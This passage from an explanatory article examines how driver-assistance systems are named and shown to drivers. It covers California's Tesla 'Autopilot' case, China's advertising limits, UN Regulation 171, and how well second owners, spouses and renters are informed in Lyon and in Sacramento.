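The same law bars names and marketing that would lead a reasonable person to think the car can drive itself. California's best-known case about names began before that law, in 2022, when the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading advertising over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative judge found against Tesla. In December 2025 the department threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars for 30 days, and gave it time to change its marketing. In February 2026 the department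 announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing, and did not impose the suspension.

The case shows a state can make a company stop using a name, but doing so took about three and a half years. The remedy also affects future buyers more than existing drivers. Someone who bought a Tesla in 2021 probably still calls the system Autopilot, and may use that word when lending the car.

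China acted faster after a Xiaomi car crash killed three people on a motorway in March 2025. At a meeting the following month, its industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems can do, to define their limits clearly, and to meet their duty to inform users. According to accounts of the meeting, the ministry also barred terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from advertisements for driver assistance.

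China's technical standard has taken longer. In January 2026, the country's representative told the UN working party that China was still developing its counterpart to Regulation 171. In July, Claims Journal reported that Chinese regulators were considering tighter oversight. Limits on advertising are quicker to introduce than a standard for displays and can keep buyers from starting out with a false idea of what the car can do, but they do little for someone who borrows the car without having seen the advertising.

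### Four drivers of the same car

Two new cars with lane centring, one sold in Lyon with a system approved under Regulation 171 and the other sold in Sacramento, illustrate who these rules cover.

California requires that a car's first buyer receive a notice naming the system and its limits. In France, Regulation 171 entitles the first buyer to free, plainly written material from the manufacturer, but nobody has to hand it over or mention it. The car's display must also distinguish stand-by from active, a subject California's notice law doesn't cover.

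Three years later, both buyers sell their cars. The second owner in Sacramento gets no notice, because the law covers the sale of new cars. But if a later update adds a partial automation feature, the second owner should get a notice. In Lyon, the maker's material should still be free and easy to find, but the second owner has to know that it exists, and may also read about features that the car lacks.

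A spouse who shares the car depends almost entirely on the car itself for information about the system. In Lyon, Regulation 171 helps with one setting the other driver may have changed, the following distance. The maker must either show the chosen distance whenever the system is active or tell the driver, at the first activation of each trip, if it is set below two seconds. A husband whose wife chose a one-second gap should be able to find out before he relies on it. In Sacramento, the spouse has no right to a notice, and the one given at delivery may have been left at home.

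Renters are in the weakest position in California, because the notice goes to the rental company as the buyer, and the law doesn't require the company to pass it on. In Lyon, under the UN rule, a renter sees the same status display as any other driver, and the emergency functions are on regardless of what the last customer did. Neither the UN rule nor the California law requires rental staff to tell customers that the car can steer itself.

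Euro NCAP gives 2 points out of 200 for a tutorial on the car's screen. The tutorial is more useful to a spouse or renter than anything else Euro NCAP rewards, because it stays with the car and they don't have to find a website. The car earns the points if it can play the tutorial, even if it doesn't offer it to a new driver.

### Flexible designs or standard symbols

Makers have a reasonable case for keeping their freedom. Regulation 171 aims to be technologically neutral, so a maker can use a head-up display, a light in the steering wheel or a vibrating seat if it works. Euro NCAP likewise lets makers propose other ways of showing status, and doesn't prescribe how a car should change from one level of help to another, because the conditions vary between cars. Perrier found that more people understood Mercedes' symbol for ACC than the official one, so making the official symbol compulsory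 would have forced Mercedes to use a symbol that fewer people understood.

Fixed rules may also not suit every country. When delegates discussed a category of "highway-like" roads in May 2026, China's expert said it was incompatible with his country's road classification (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, 2026). A display that uses this category might mean little to a Chinese driver.

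The main argument for standards is that people change cars. An owner has time to learn that a blue wheel means the car is steering, but a renter has only a few minutes in a car park. *Clearing the Confusion*, published by motoring and safety organisations, calls for common names so that someone who has learned a function in one car can recognise it in another. UNECE's introduction goes further and calls for a uniform standard covering displays, modes, messages and ways of overriding the system, so that every driver could be prepared to use different makers' systems safely.

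Overriding may be the most important item on that list. A common symbol would show drivers that steering help has stopped, but cars would still differ in when it stops. Regulation 171 requires braking to end speed control but doesn't specify what happens to the steering, so the nine brands can continue to differ in the way Kim and colleagues found. Drivers who brake lightly on a bend would benefit more from knowing beforehand whether steering help will stop than from a clearer symbol afterwards.

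A useful standard could set one colour for "the car is steering", one plain phrase for "you are steering" and one response to braking, and leave the graphics, sounds and screens to carmakers. Before making the colour and phrase compulsory, regulators should test them on people who have never used such a car.

Regulators can still make changes of this kind. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a draft supplement to the original regulation would clarify that the default state is off and revise the notice about following distance, and the working party sent it on for a vote in November 2026. The task force that prepares the amendments has otherwise paused until it receives feedback and concrete proposals.
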